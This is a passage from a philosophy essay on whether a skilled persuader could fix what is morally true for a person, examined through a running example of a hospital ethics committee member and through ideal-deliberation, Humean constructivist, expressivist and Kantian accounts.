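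The theorist could settle this by stipulating that the test applies to the whole course of one arguer's influence on one listener. The result would then depend on the listener. In the small model, the adviser could choose Tomas's conclusion if he initially favored his two principles equally, but not if he strongly favored the utilitarian one. The same conversations would therefore be suspect in the first case and acceptable in the second. That seems right, since control is a relation between an arguer and a listener. However, the test would also make a brilliant teacher's influence suspect if she could have persuaded her students that slavery is right, even if she would never do so.

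The reason for the test has a more basic problem. Normally we distrust a persuader who could have convinced us of anything, because our being convinced is then no evidence that she is right. Carlsmith notes that we can't give this reason when there is no independent truth. A constitutive theorist can say only that it seems bad for someone else's wishes to decide what is right for Tomas. Many people will agree, but they are expressing a value that some deliberators may not share.

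Even a perfect exclusion clause would not give Tomas an answer if his principles start out evenly balanced. It would prevent anyone else from choosing his conclusion, but the conclusion could still depend on chance.

### Letting the person choose the clause

The theorist could instead leave the choice of clause to S, who may have views about which influences to trust. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took this approach in 2004, when he proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, where these wishes agreed with one another. He also wanted the system to work this out in the way people would wish.

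On this approach, if a woman wishes that flattery didn't sway her, it doesn't sway the idealized version of her. The theorist doesn't need a moral truth about flattery. This is probably the best answer to Enoch about arguers, because it improves people in the way they want, for the reason they want it. It also fits a point that Sobel makes against Enoch. Most people don't feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more, which is why visitors ask locals where to eat. But many would feel alienated from desires that a stranger had planned for them. A theorist can use that fact about them without saying whether the stranger's plans are good.

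However, some people don't want protection. A man who trusts his preacher completely may want to believe whatever the preacher would bring him to believe. If he chooses his own clause, it will allow the preacher's influence, and the preacher then decides what is true for him. Others may want both to be open to every argument and not to be controlled by anyone, and the adviser's month satisfies the first wish but frustrates the second.

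We might give priority to a person's wishes about her own wishes. Carlsmith considers someone who wants a co-worker to suffer and also wishes that she didn't want this. Idealizers usually suppose that her better self would lose the spiteful desire. But both desires are hers, and Carlsmith asks why one should take priority just because it is about the other. The answer matters for exclusion clauses, because a wish not to be persuaded in certain ways is a wish about how one's other attitudes may change. If such wishes don't automatically take priority, the desire to be carried along by a great speaker counts too.

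Present attitudes about influence can also be foolish. Carlsmith mentions people who would lock in their current beliefs so early that they never learned much, and people who would cheerfully agree to look at whirling pixels that were about to reprogram them. If S's present attitudes about influence determine the clause, S can't be wrong about it. This defeats much of the purpose of idealization, which was to allow that S could be mistaken.

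The adviser could exploit this too. She might spend the year before Tomas's reflection persuading him that an honest person hears every argument to the end and never asks who arranged it. He would then choose a clause that allows her involvement, even if she had said nothing about surgeons.

### Why self-approval is cheap

The natural response, that Tomas wouldn't choose that clause if he thought about it properly, needs an explanation of "properly". The response is circular if "properly" means "under the conditions he would choose if he thought about it properly".

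A theorist could accept the circularity and require only that S would endorse the process after going through it, but Carlsmith found this test too easy to pass. If a committee's rule is that the chairman decides everything, and he likes his position, he will decide to keep the rule. The rule then passes the test even though nobody else had a say.

The brainwasher in Carlsmith's paperclip example can get the victim to approve of the brainwashing with almost no extra effort. Someone who now values only paperclips will be glad not to have wasted a lifetime on friends and music, so the brainwasher doesn't have to instill a separate belief that brainwashing is legitimate.

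The requirement does exclude some processes. If the adviser had converted Tomas to the view that people should reject any moral opinion they owe to someone else's persuasion, Tomas would have had to reject both that view and the month of persuasion that produced it. A philosophy course that made its students doubt the value of philosophy courses would also fail. So the requirement excludes some processes that teach self-criticism but admits those that produce confident fanatics.

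Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded to Carlsmith with a more careful version. He agrees that we shouldn't accept just any process that approves itself, and hopes to avoid the problem by having people take small steps and approve each one before taking it. Nobody who cares about friends and music would approve a step that left him caring only about paperclips, so the method blocks brainwashing that happens in a single step.

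Requiring approval of each conversation in advance doesn't block gradual change, as Tomas's case suggested when he approved every step of both months. Adapting the small model shows why. Suppose P starts at 8 and Q at 5, and leave out the step in which he restores coherence. Tomas agrees to any conversation that he expects to move each score by no more than half a point. Each of the adviser's conversations lowers P by half a point and raises Q by the same amount. After four, P is at 6 and Q is at 7. Tomas approved each conversation in advance, but at the start he would have refused a single one that moved each score by two points.

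The theorist could also require that the original Tomas approve of every later position. This would stop the drift, but it would also stop some moral progress. A slave owner's son who becomes an abolitionist by small steps may reach a position that would have disgusted him as a boy. To allow changes like his while still blocking the arguer's, the theorist would have to say which changes are progress.

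It also matters who proposes the steps. If Tomas thinks of each one himself, the adviser has little control over where they lead. If she offers him a choice of two conversations every evening, he can approve each step and still end up where she wants.

Adding more checks to the deliberation doesn't give a natural place to stop. Carlsmith imagines being told that what is valuable for him is what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step for another thousand years. He asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more supervisors for the supervisors. Any limit seems to leave room for a mistake that a longer process would have caught.

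Supervision can also fail when a reader is sincerely converted. Suppose one copy of the altruist stays behind while others go into a locked room to read the egoist novel. She reads their report only if they pass a lie-detector test on whether they came across a dangerous idea. The test would catch a copy who knew that the book had corrupted her, but a sincere convert would pass because she believed she had found a better view of life, not a dangerous idea. The supervisor could refuse reports from anyone who had changed her mind, but then she would learn nothing from sending readers in.

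Christiano calls ideal endorsement a useful heuristic for what is good, but agrees with Carlsmith that it doesn't really work as a definition. He has in mind people who are too busy fending off catastrophe or competing with one another to think well, and who could reasonably trust a version of themselves without those pressures. He expects the heuristic to lose its value quickly after the obvious improvements, and the hard question is then which kinds of idealization are best. He thinks even the easy steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and an early step can favour some over others. For Tomas, the obvious improvements would be sleep, time and accurate information about transplants. Few people would object to these, and an adviser who offered only these could do little to steer him.

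### Persuasive philosophy and correct philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, doubts that we can distinguish correct philosophy from philosophy optimized to persuade us. He is worried partly about AI systems that might one day do philosophy for people, but human advisers raise the same difficulty. People can check a mathematical proof line by line and test a drug in a trial, but they mostly check a philosophical argument by considering it carefully and seeing whether it still convinces them. An arguer who is persuasive enough can pass that check with a bad argument.

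For a realist, this is the familiar problem of what Tomas has grounds to believe, but on the constitutive reading it is unclear what he is failing to tell apart. If correct moral philosophy is whatever would convince him in ideal conditions, then any argument the adviser has optimized until it would convince him in those conditions is correct. She could make a mistake only by breaking one of the conditions. So the theorist can make sense of Dai's worry only with an exclusion clause, and only for the methods that clause bans. If it bans falsehoods and hypnosis, Dai can still ask whether a truthful and entirely persuasive argument might be wrong, and the theorist has to answer that it couldn't be.

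Dai doesn't assume that realism is true. He has suggested treating ideal-deliberation accounts as a placeholder until people understand the nature of morality better. He compares them to the view that we should believe whatever an idealized version of us would believe about mathematics, which might have been sensible when people understood mathematics less well. Carlsmith once thought of them similarly. He reasoned that if there are moral truths that ideal reflection would track, reflecting is the way to find them, and if there are truths it might miss, reflecting is still a person's best attempt. If there are no moral truths, he thought, there is nothing beyond what we would ideally endorse. His doubts about privileged processes of reflection have since made him more sceptical of this view.

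Someone who is unsure in this way does have a reason to exclude the adviser. If there may be a moral truth about the surgeon, it is worth protecting Tomas from someone who could lead him to either answer regardless of which is true, and little is lost if there turns out to be no such truth. But this is a reason for caution about what Tomas believes, and it depends on the possibility that the constitutive reading is false, so a theorist who was certain of that reading couldn't use it.

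## Humean constructivism: when changed attitudes change the truth

Most theorists who want to keep the adviser from deciding moral questions have to keep her out of ideal reflection. Street doesn't have to, because on her account a person's reasons follow from their standpoint whether or not they ever reflect. To change Tomas's reasons, the adviser has to change his standpoint, since choosing what he thinks about first doesn't change what follows from it.

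### What follows from a standpoint

Guardo quotes Street's 2008 definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, on which a fact is a reason for an agent, A, to do something if and because the judgment that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Greif explains that the judgment withstands scrutiny if those other judgments and the non-normative facts entail it. Any mistakes A makes about her reasons are therefore mistakes "on her own terms", as Street puts it.

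Street needs rules for working out what a set of judgments entails. A rule that bound people whatever they valued would look like the independent truth she rejects, so she argues that the rules are part of what judging is. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a course handout, gives an example. Someone thinks she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that flying is the only way, but thinks she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Street holds that nobody can make all three judgments at once in full awareness. Someone who claimed to make them would not count as judging, just as someone without children does not count as a parent.

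These rules don't favour any particular values. Street contrasts the organism that values only its survival with one that values only its death. The second makes no mistake in valuing death, and it has a reason to eat the poisonous plant that the first has a reason to avoid.

Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula applies the same point to a human being. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has his facts right, reasons well and has no other values that count against torture. Street accepts that such a man could exist and would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. She thinks most people have similar reasons only because they have similar values and circumstances, largely due to a shared human nature. In 2012 she wrote that someone who had entered the world with radically different values would have had radically different reasons. She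 was discussing people who start out with different values, but the same reasoning applies to a man whose values change at fifty.

### A bad inference and a new standpoint

In the earlier examples, Tomas was evenly balanced between his two principles, so his standpoint may have implied nothing about the surgeon. Suppose instead that his deepest conviction at the start is that nobody may use a patient merely as a source of help for others. He also cares, but less deeply, about saving as many people as possible.

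The adviser reminds Tomas that he would turn the trolley. She says he therefore already accepts killing one person to save five, so consistency requires him to let the surgeon operate. Tomas can't see what is wrong with this and gives in. But he had approved of turning the trolley because it doesn't use the man on the side track, whereas the surgeon does use the sixth patient. Given his deepest conviction, it is still true for him that the surgeon may not kill, even though the adviser has changed his opinion. His sister could know this better than he does if she knew what he valued and reasoned more carefully.

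Now suppose she gives him no argument and instead places him for a year on a ward with patients who need transplants, as before. He gradually stops caring whether a treatment uses anyone and cares mainly about how many people die. When he then judges that the surgeon may kill, he makes no mistake, because his old conviction is gone and the new judgment follows from his current values. That judgment would have been false for him a year ago and is now true, although nothing about surgeons or patients has changed.

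The adviser can also use bad inferences to give someone a new standpoint. Greif describes an agent who holds five judgments and mistakenly gives up one that the others support. Her reasons now depend on the remaining four. She then makes further mistakes of the same kind, giving up another judgment and adopting a new one. She ends up with reasons that have nothing in common with her original ones. Greif objects that on Street's account, what is right for someone may depend on her past mistakes, and he thinks this makes it harder to take morality seriously.

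After accepting the bad argument about the trolley, Tomas might likewise decide that his old conviction was a prejudice and train himself out of it.

| Stage | What Tomas values most | What he judges | What is true for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he meets the adviser | Not using patients | The surgeon may not kill | The surgeon may not kill |
| Just after the bad inference | Not using patients | The surgeon may kill | The surgeon may not kill |
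| After he gives up the conviction because of it | Saving the most people | The surgeon may kill | The surgeon may kill |
| After a year on the ward instead, with no bad inference | Saving the most people | The surgeon may kill | The surgeon may kill |

The third row assumes that nothing else in his standpoint supports the old conviction. If he still believes that patients must consent to what doctors do to them, and that a hospital may not treat anyone as stock, those judgments may entail that the surgeon may not kill. Giving up the conviction would then be a mistake that he can correct. To make the new claim true, the adviser would have to remove the supporting judgments too. That would be hard with an aversion to cruelty, which is probably connected to much of what a person cares about, but easier with an opinion about whether people may sell their kidneys, which might rest on one or two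 judgments.

### Telling a mistake from a change

All this assumes that we can tell whether Tomas has misapplied his values or changed them, and Greif doubts that Street can. In her example, Alex enjoys smoking but also values his long-term health and has projects for his seventies that depend on it. According to Street, Alex may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. Greif asks us to suppose that Alex understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking indefinitely. If the only evidence is what Alex says and does, we can't tell whether he is failing to live by his values or has changed them, so Greif concludes that Street can't claim that he has made a mistake.

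But the difficulty may lie in finding out whether Tomas's values changed. His sister could show him that the trolley argument overlooked the difference between diverting a threat and using a person. If he says that she is right and that he had lost sight of something, his values probably hadn't changed, but if he sees the difference and no longer cares about it, they probably had. Her explanation is an influence too, and if she were clever enough, she could talk him into a value he never had. But in ordinary cases people can often distinguish being reminded of what they care about from being won over to something new, so Greif's argument doesn't show that the two are the same.

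Street's view that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint creates a further difficulty. She claims that constructivism itself follows from every standpoint. In reply, Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually believes what her evidence makes likely but holds that she shouldn't draw a conclusion if it would make her severely depressed. Street's argument for constructivism relies on principles about evidence that someone like Shannon needn't accept.

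An arguer could exploit this. Suppose the adviser led Tomas to believe that people should never accept an objection that would make them distrust a friend. If accepting his sister's objection to the trolley argument meant distrusting the adviser, the objection would then give Tomas no reason to change his mind, even though the argument would be as bad as before. The rules that Street treats as part of judging would still prevent him from accepting an open contradiction, but they leave most standards of evidence up to him.

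### Accepting the change

The simplest response for a Humean is to accept that the truth for Tomas has changed. This avoids the problem of many endpoints, because the claim about the surgeon is true relative to one standpoint and false relative to another, without contradiction. A Humean already accepts that people's values come from evolution, upbringing and luck. An adviser is another such cause, and it would be odd to accept the influence of a childhood illness on someone's values but not the influence of a conversation.

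The consequences of this response are less alarming than they may seem. Suppose a preacher gets a widower to value giving the preacher his money above all else. If the widower's new values are coherent, it is true for him that he should hand over his savings. But the preacher's reasons depend on the preacher's own values, and if these include honesty, he may have conclusive reason to refuse the money. The widower's daughter may also have good reason to stop the gift, because her reasons depend on her own values. Still, the Humean can't say that the widower is making a mistake, and many people will think that he obviously is.

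Greif adds that on Street's account people can't properly assess their distant past and future selves. In his example, which develops an idea of Gary Jaeger's, Alex once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. If the younger Alex had the facts wrong, or suppressed a strong commitment to equality, then even at the time he had conclusive reason not to join. But if he had learned all the relevant facts and was a racist at heart, then on Street's account he had no such reason, and Greif argues that the older Alex can't be right to regret what he did. Greif suggests that a constructivist could say Alex's regret really expresses what he values now, but notes that she would then have to explain why regret seems to be about the past.

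The objection seems sound for judgments about reasons. Still, Alex can regret the suffering he caused, and his present values can give him conclusive reason to make amends. Bernard Williams held that we can call a man cruel without claiming that he has a reason to behave differently, and Alex could say the same of his younger self. But he can't say that his younger self overlooked a reason he had at the time.

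Greif's claim about the future is harder to accept. He argues that if someone is going to change radically, she can't correctly judge whether she wants to become that later person, and so can't legitimately set long-term goals for who she wants to be. But when a woman is deciding whether to join a sect, what she should choose depends on her present standpoint. If she values her friends and the sect would make her despise them, she has a reason to stay away. Greif's argument shows only that she can't call her future self mistaken once that self has different and coherent values.

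Even so, the Humean has trouble describing recovery. Suppose the adviser converts Tomas in April, and his sister wins him back in June. He would naturally say that he was wrong about the surgeon in May. On Street's account, he was wrong only if his old values survived the conversion. In real cases they probably would, since the changes researchers have measured after persuasion are mostly partial and tend to fade. He could then correctly say that he had gone against his own values. But if the conversion replaced those values entirely, he has to say that it was true for him in May that the surgeon was allowed to kill.

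### Tying truth to earlier or actual attitudes

A Humean who dislikes this result could hold that the truth for Tomas depends on the standpoint he had before the adviser arrived. His conversion would then be a mistake, however coherent his new values were. But she has to explain why his earlier standpoint should determine the truth, because ordinary moral growth also replaces values. If Alex's standpoint at twenty had permanently settled what was true for him, he would have been right to stay in the Klan. Someone might reply that Alex outgrew his values, whereas the adviser took Tomas's away. But the Humean would need an exclusion clause after all to distinguish these changes without assuming that racism is worse than opposing it.

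There is also no obvious date to choose. Tomas's parents and teachers persuaded him too, and before anyone had influenced him, he was an infant with hardly any standpoint.

The proposal also fits badly with the idea that made Humean constructivism attractive. Greif traces that idea partly to Williams, for whom something can be a reason for a person only if she can recognise its force from her own point of view. After the year on the ward, Tomas could remember and accurately describe his old conviction, but it would no longer move him. If it still settled what he should do, his reasons would come from values he no longer holds.

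Street's account of whose values matter supports the same conclusion. She gives priority to an agent's deepest values because she identifies the agent with them. *Applications in Metaethics* objects that this is a normative assumption and doesn't follow from the concept of valuing. But even if we grant the assumption, it favours Tomas's current values. If the adviser has replaced his most central values, then in Street's sense he has become someone else, and the earlier Tomas has no more claim to decide for him than a stranger would.

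The earlier Tomas does have some authority over what happens before the change. If he judges that he has conclusive reason never to help kill a patient, and knows that the adviser would bring him to do it, then by Street's rule he has a reason to avoid her, as a necessary means. He could write to the hospital asking it to remove him from the committee if he ever comes to favour killing patients for their organs. But if he met her anyway and she converted him, he would then have an equally good reason to get the letter back.

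Street noticed conflicts of this kind when discussing Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. On one interpretation, his preferences change at midnight, so once Tuesday comes he minds the pain like anyone else. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her point that the man's earlier and later stages would then be at war, with the earlier ones arranging for the Tuesday one to suffer. Each stage has reasons from its own standpoint, and Street's account has no further standpoint for deciding between them.

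Another way to fix the standard is to say that moral truth depends on the attitudes we *actually* have. If a wall is green, "the colour the wall actually is" refers to green even when we imagine the wall painted red. Similarly, if cruelty is wrong because of our actual attitudes, it is still wrong in an imagined case where an arguer has persuaded everyone to enjoy it, because we judge that case by the attitudes we really have.

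This works only against a hypothetical arguer, because once a real one has persuaded Tomas, his new attitudes are his actual ones. The theorist could stipulate that only attitudes up to today count, but that would favour an earlier standpoint again. People who made the same stipulation in a slave-owning society would have protected slavery from every later critic. Lewis considered this use of "actual" in his 1989 paper and thought it made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it.

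### Relying on more than one standpoint

The adviser only has to change Tomas's attitudes to change what is true for him. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, defends a version of Humean constructivism on which moral norms develop through a community's history, including its disagreements and demands for justice. He compares values to money, law and soccer tournaments, which exist only because people accept them but don't depend on what any one person accepts.

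Maclure argues that no one individual can make us give up the equal dignity of all human beings. Someone who refuses to treat others as equals violates ethical and legal norms, and other people will blame him. If the adviser converts only Tomas, the norm against killing patients for their organs does not change, so the adviser can't change the moral truth by persuading one person. A community can also condemn Caligula by standards that don't depend on his desires.

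A community can also change its mind, however, and Maclure accepts that objective moral norms can change if criticism is forceful and widespread. He finds it hard to imagine that people today would give up equal dignity unless forced to. He may be right, since many laws and institutions depend on it. But an arguer who controlled schools and newspapers for two generations could gradually weaken the judgments around the norm, as the adviser did with Tomas's, until the community had a new standpoint. She might need much less time to change norms that fewer laws and institutions depend on, such as how much people owe to animals or distant strangers.

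Maclure denies that his view lets the majority decide. He also requires that moral judgments cohere. In the case of assisted dying, he compares the question with judgments that many people already accept, such as that patients may refuse life-saving treatment and that doctors may sedate dying patients until they die. A critic can appeal to these judgments against majority opinion. But an arguer could instead begin with the judgments that doctors shouldn't kill and that frail people need protection from pressure. If the settled judgments support both sides, the community is in the same position as Tomas when he had two equally strong principles.

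Letting the community's standpoint decide also removes one reason some people are drawn to Street's account, which is that a person's mistakes are mistakes by her own standards. A lone dissenter with coherent values can then be wrong by standards she rejects. Maclure might answer that early opponents of slavery could appeal to other values their community already held. They often could, but whether they were right would depend on what those values happened to be.

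Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, also builds on Street but looks for judgments that hold across standpoints. He calls this property standpoint-invariance, and argues that when we claim a judgment is objective, we claim it has this property. If the judgment that cruelty is wrong holds from both Tomas's old standpoint and his new one, the adviser hasn't changed its truth by changing his standpoint.

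How much protection this gives depends on which standpoints we include. If we include every coherent standpoint, even Caligula's, a Humean can expect few moral judgments to hold from all of them, though a Kantian constructivist expects some requirements to bind every agent. If we include only the standpoints of people now alive, an arguer can affect the result by converting enough of them. If we include every standpoint a human being could come to have, no arguer can change the set, because it already contains any standpoint she could produce. But a judgment then survives only if nobody could argue any human being out of it. This is much like requiring Tomas to endorse a claim at the end of every path, and it leaves out many contested questions for the same reason.

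Hopster thinks that ordinary moral thought is committed only to degrees of objectivity, and cites surveys in support. In a 2013 study, Wright and colleagues counted participants as treating an issue as objective if they thought that at least one of two people who disagreed about it must be mistaken. Most participants classified first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15% of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60% and 85%. So a Humean who concludes that the truth about abortion varies between people, while the truth about bank robbery hardly varies, may be close to what many people already think.

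The surveys measure how objective people think an issue is, not how widely a judgment holds. People might be wrong to regard abortion as a matter of opinion, or might be certain about robbery only because nobody has seriously tried to change their minds. An arguer could also try to change their views about objectivity. If she persuaded Tomas that killing for organs was a matter of personal opinion, he might stop defending his view before she had offered any argument against it.

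### The expressivist reply

Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans and do not describe facts. Simon Blackburn argued that they can answer the worry about a controlling arguer, though they might seem even more exposed to it than Street. He thought the worry mistakes a moral claim for a claim about how moral truth works. On his view, someone who says that cruelty would be fine if we were persuaded that it was is approving of letting our opinions decide whether cruelty is acceptable. Most people disapprove of that, because they think cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims, who would suffer just as much if the torturer were persuaded. So they should reject the claim, and they can do so without believing in moral facts that are independent of all attitudes.

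In Gibbard's version, to judge that one must not be cruel is, roughly, to plan not to be cruel, and a plan can cover situations in which one's opinions are different. A man who knows that drink makes him reckless can decide at lunch not to drive home that night, even if he feels able to by then. Tomas can likewise plan not to support the surgeon, even if someone later convinces him that he should.

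Gibbard's view also covers cases in which a persuader has already succeeded. According to Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Gibbard thinks we can agree that someone's plan makes sense, because it followed the advice of a person he trusted, and still insist that it is incorrect, because he chose a bad adviser. Many people would want to say something close to this about Tomas after his conversion. Street can say it only if Tomas's new judgment conflicts with the rest of his standpoint, whereas an expressivist can say it even if his new values fit together perfectly, because she judges by her own.

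But the converted Tomas can give the same reply. He will say that even if his sister talked him back into his old squeamishness, it would still be right for the surgeon to save the five. Neither he nor his earlier self thinks that persuasion makes moral claims true, and each is sure that the other is wrong. The expressivist will say that we have to take a side, and that taking one is a moral judgment. This is a reasonable answer to someone who already has a view, but it doesn't help someone who is undecided and wants to know whether to listen to the adviser.

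Street can't simply borrow Blackburn's reply either, because she means her view as an account of what makes moral claims true, and he offers no such account. He explains why people have moral attitudes, and treats what makes cruelty wrong as a moral question, to be answered by pointing to the victim's pain. Some philosophers think Humean constructivists would do best to restate their view in expressivist terms. They could then use his reply, but they would no longer hold that endorsement makes anything right or wrong.

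The adviser can still affect how an expressivist understands his own mistakes. On Blackburn's account, when someone thinks that one of his moral views might be wrong, he is roughly thinking that he would give it up if his outlook improved. He has to judge what counts as an improvement by the outlook he already has. If the adviser had first persuaded Tomas that feeling less disgust is always an improvement, Tomas would take losing his horror at the surgeon as a sign that he was learning.

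## Kantian constructivism: limits that no arguer could move

Once the adviser has given Tomas a coherent set of new values, a Humean can't say he is wrong to act on them. Kantian constructivists think one value would always survive her efforts, because anyone who acts for reasons is committed to it. Korsgaard gives the best-known argument for this view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992).

### From acting to valuing humanity

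On Korsgaard's account, other animals simply act on their desires, but people can notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. Suppose Tomas is tired and feels like skipping a committee meeting. Because he can step back from the impulse, its strength doesn't settle what he should do. He has to decide whether it is a reason to skip, and for Korsgaard a desire gives someone a reason if it survives such reflection.

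To decide, he needs a principle, perhaps that people may rest when others can manage without them. Following Kant, Korsgaard argues that this principle can't come from outside his will, since he could always ask why he should accept one that did. So the only requirement at this stage is that he act on a principle he could will as a law. She calls this the categorical imperative and distinguishes it from the moral law, which tells people to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together. An egoist who consistently serves her own interests also has a law, so she has made no mistake so far.

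The law a person adopts depends on her practical identity, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She may think of herself as a mother, a Catholic or a psychiatrist, and her obligations come from what that identity forbids. These identities are as open to an arguer's influence as the values in Street's account. If the adviser persuaded a psychiatrist to despise her profession, any obligations that came only from that role would presumably end.

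Korsgaard next tries to reach something that doesn't vary. Without some practical identity, a person would have no reasons and couldn't act. People need one because they are reflective creatures, whatever else they are. So when Tomas treats any identity as a source of reasons, he assumes that it matters whether creatures like him live up to their identities. Korsgaard concludes that he must value his own humanity, meaning his nature as a creature that needs reasons and gives them to itself. Kant argued similarly that we take things to be important because they are important to us, and so must take ourselves to be important. Korsgaard later restates the argument in *Valuing Our Humanity*, writing that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, "we express the value we necessarily place upon ourselves".

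### Denying a duty without ending it

Suppose for now that the argument works and also gives Tomas a duty to respect other people. The adviser might still convince him that people don't matter. Tomas could believe this sincerely and defend it well, but every decision he made would rely on the value he denied. Similarly, a friend might persuade a man that he doesn't know any English, but the man would show that he does whenever he said so in English.

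On Street's account, the adviser can change what is true for Tomas by removing the values that support it. On Korsgaard's, to do that she would have to remove a value he can't lose while he still acts for reasons. The Kantian therefore doesn't need to keep her out of his deliberation, however many evenings she has and whatever order she raises the cases in. Korsgaard uses Joseph Butler's distinction between power and authority to explain why people should follow their own reflective judgments even though they often don't. The distinction also applies to the adviser, who has power over what Tomas thinks but no authority over what he ought to do.

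Guardo describes this kind of objectivity as a very strong form of intersubjectivity, because on Korsgaard's view certain moral judgments are true relative to every possible standpoint, whereas objectivity in the realist's sense requires truth independent of all standpoints. The difference doesn't help an arguer, since she can only move people from one standpoint to another.

It matters when the commitment begins. Korsgaard writes that "if you believe my argument you can now see that this is your identity". She also grants that people in other societies, who understood wrongdoing as sin or dishonour, had different conceptions of themselves. If Tomas's duty began only when he came to think of himself as valuable in the right way, an arguer could prevent it from beginning by keeping him away from philosophy. So the Kantian has to hold that the commitment was implicit in his choices all along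 and that the argument only makes him aware of it. Korsgaard seems to intend this, since she says that nobody could reject this identity.

### From one's own humanity to other people's

So far Tomas is committed only to valuing himself. Korsgaard rejects the argument that consistency extends this commitment to others, so that if his humanity makes his desires count, the sixth patient's humanity must make the patient's desires count too. Consistency requires Tomas to admit that the patient's life gives the patient reasons, just as his own life gives him reasons, but it doesn't require him to share the patient's reasons, any more than a chess player who sees why her opponent wants to win must help him. Korsgaard adds that the argument would at best show that Tomas owes it to himself, not to the patient, to treat the patient well.

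Korsgaard argues instead that reasons can't be private, adapting Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. If a word referred to a sensation that only the speaker could identify, any use that seemed right to him would be right, so there would be no difference between correct and incorrect use. To use a word meaningfully, one must bind oneself by a rule that one could break and that could also bind other people. Korsgaard thinks that reasons work the same way. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, each treats the other's commitments as relevant to a single shared decision. When a victim asks her tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him, he realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop. He thereby acknowledges that people can oblige one another simply by being people.

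An egoist can accept much of this. His reasons aren't private in Wittgenstein's sense, because anyone can understand them. But understanding a burglar's reason for wanting your television gives you no reason to hand it over. The egoist may also say that he would resent being tormented and would try to stop it, without thinking that the tormentor had any reason to stop. Korsgaard replies that anyone who hears the victim's words as words has already acknowledged that she is someone. But a con man can listen closely to his victims without giving their interests any weight.

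Philosophers have looked for other ways to make this step. Ben-Moshe, in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, notes that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public, and uses Adam Smith's theory of moral sentiments to defend a qualified version of her conclusion. But if the link between valuing oneself and valuing others depends on sentiments, an arguer might be able to weaken the link by weakening the sentiments. Samuel (2022) explores the idea that agency is social, because being an agent involves standing in relations of mutual recognition with other agents. An egoist would then need other people to be an agent at all. But it isn't obvious that agency involves so much, and Walden doubts that people have to think of themselves as social creatures to reason about what to do. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* attributes to her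 the view that what we all value is the identity of a potential citizen in a "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings living by laws they could all accept. That identity already includes other people, but an egoist will deny that he has it.

If the step fails, the Kantian still has a value that no arguer can remove, but it is the value each person places on himself. The adviser could make Tomas an egoist without violating it.

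Korsgaard's own account of conversation also gives the adviser access to Tomas's deliberation. She compares the mind of anyone who understands a language to a town square, which other people can enter at any time by speaking. She adds that other people's demands are only candidates for reasons, so Tomas has to consider them but may reject them. Even so, if this openness gives him his duties to the patient, he can't have those duties without also being open to the adviser.

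### Whether agency has any authority

Street denies that any "substantive moral conclusions are entailed from within the standpoint of normative judgment as such", in a passage Walden quotes. She accepts rules that bind anyone who makes judgments about reasons, such as the rule about necessary means, but she thinks Caligula can follow them all.

She also presents Kantians with a dilemma, which arises when Tomas asks whether it really matters what human beings do. If he uses his existing values to answer, someone with different values might answer differently. If he sets all his values aside first, by the constructivist's own account he has no standard left by which an answer could be correct, and a Kantian who insists there is a correct answer anyway has become a realist.

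Korsgaard responds that Tomas has to say yes, because he has to act. But acting seems to require only that he treat something as mattering, and Caligula does that when he pursues other people's suffering. It doesn't obviously require that he also value his own capacity to treat things as mattering. A woman can care a great deal about her roses without thinking it important that there be creatures who care about roses.

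Enoch raises a different objection, which would apply even if every agent had to value humanity. He imagines a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever the Kantian says is essential to agency. When the Kantian says that nobody can act without valuing humanity, the shmagent replies that he is happy to do something slightly different from acting. Someone who ignores the rules of chess isn't playing chess, but this is a criticism only if he has a reason to play. If the Kantian says that people have a reason to be agents, that reason must come from something other than the nature of agency, and the theory no longer explains all reasons.

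The usual reply is that people can't decline agency the way they can decline a game of chess. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do. Enoch answers that even if people can't avoid an activity, it doesn't follow that its standards have authority over them. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no reason to care whether he plays well.

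*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a more modest reply: perhaps nobody has a reason to be an agent, but the nature of agency could still give authoritative reasons to those who are agents. In the same way, parents have reasons to feed their children even if they had no reason to become parents. This reply is probably enough against an arguer, because Tomas is an agent, and telling him that he might have been a shmagent doesn't release him from any reasons that agency gives him. But it shows only that agency could be a source of reasons, not that these include reasons to respect other people.

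Humeans face the objection too. *Rationality, Shmationality* (Leffler 2024) raises similar worries about attempts to base even the rules of consistent thought and action on the nature of agency. Street explains her rule about necessary means as part of what it is to judge that one has a reason. If Enoch's objection succeeds, an arguer could ask Tomas why he should care about judging when he could do something slightly different that lets him ignore the means to his ends.

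### What a duty of respect settles

Even if Korsgaard's whole argument works, it leaves open which obligations people have. She means it to show where obligation comes from, and she leaves the other question for "another day". Walden doubts that the answer will always be clear. For example, must someone who acts only on principles she could will as laws leave a note when she dents a parked car? May someone who treats people as ends, and never merely as means, break one man's arm to save fifty others from death?

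Suppose that Tomas has a duty to respect persons, that no arguer can end this duty, and that his committee is considering the case of a patient called Ruth. She has a few weeks to live and is in pain that no drug relieves. She thinks clearly and has asked her doctor to help her die.

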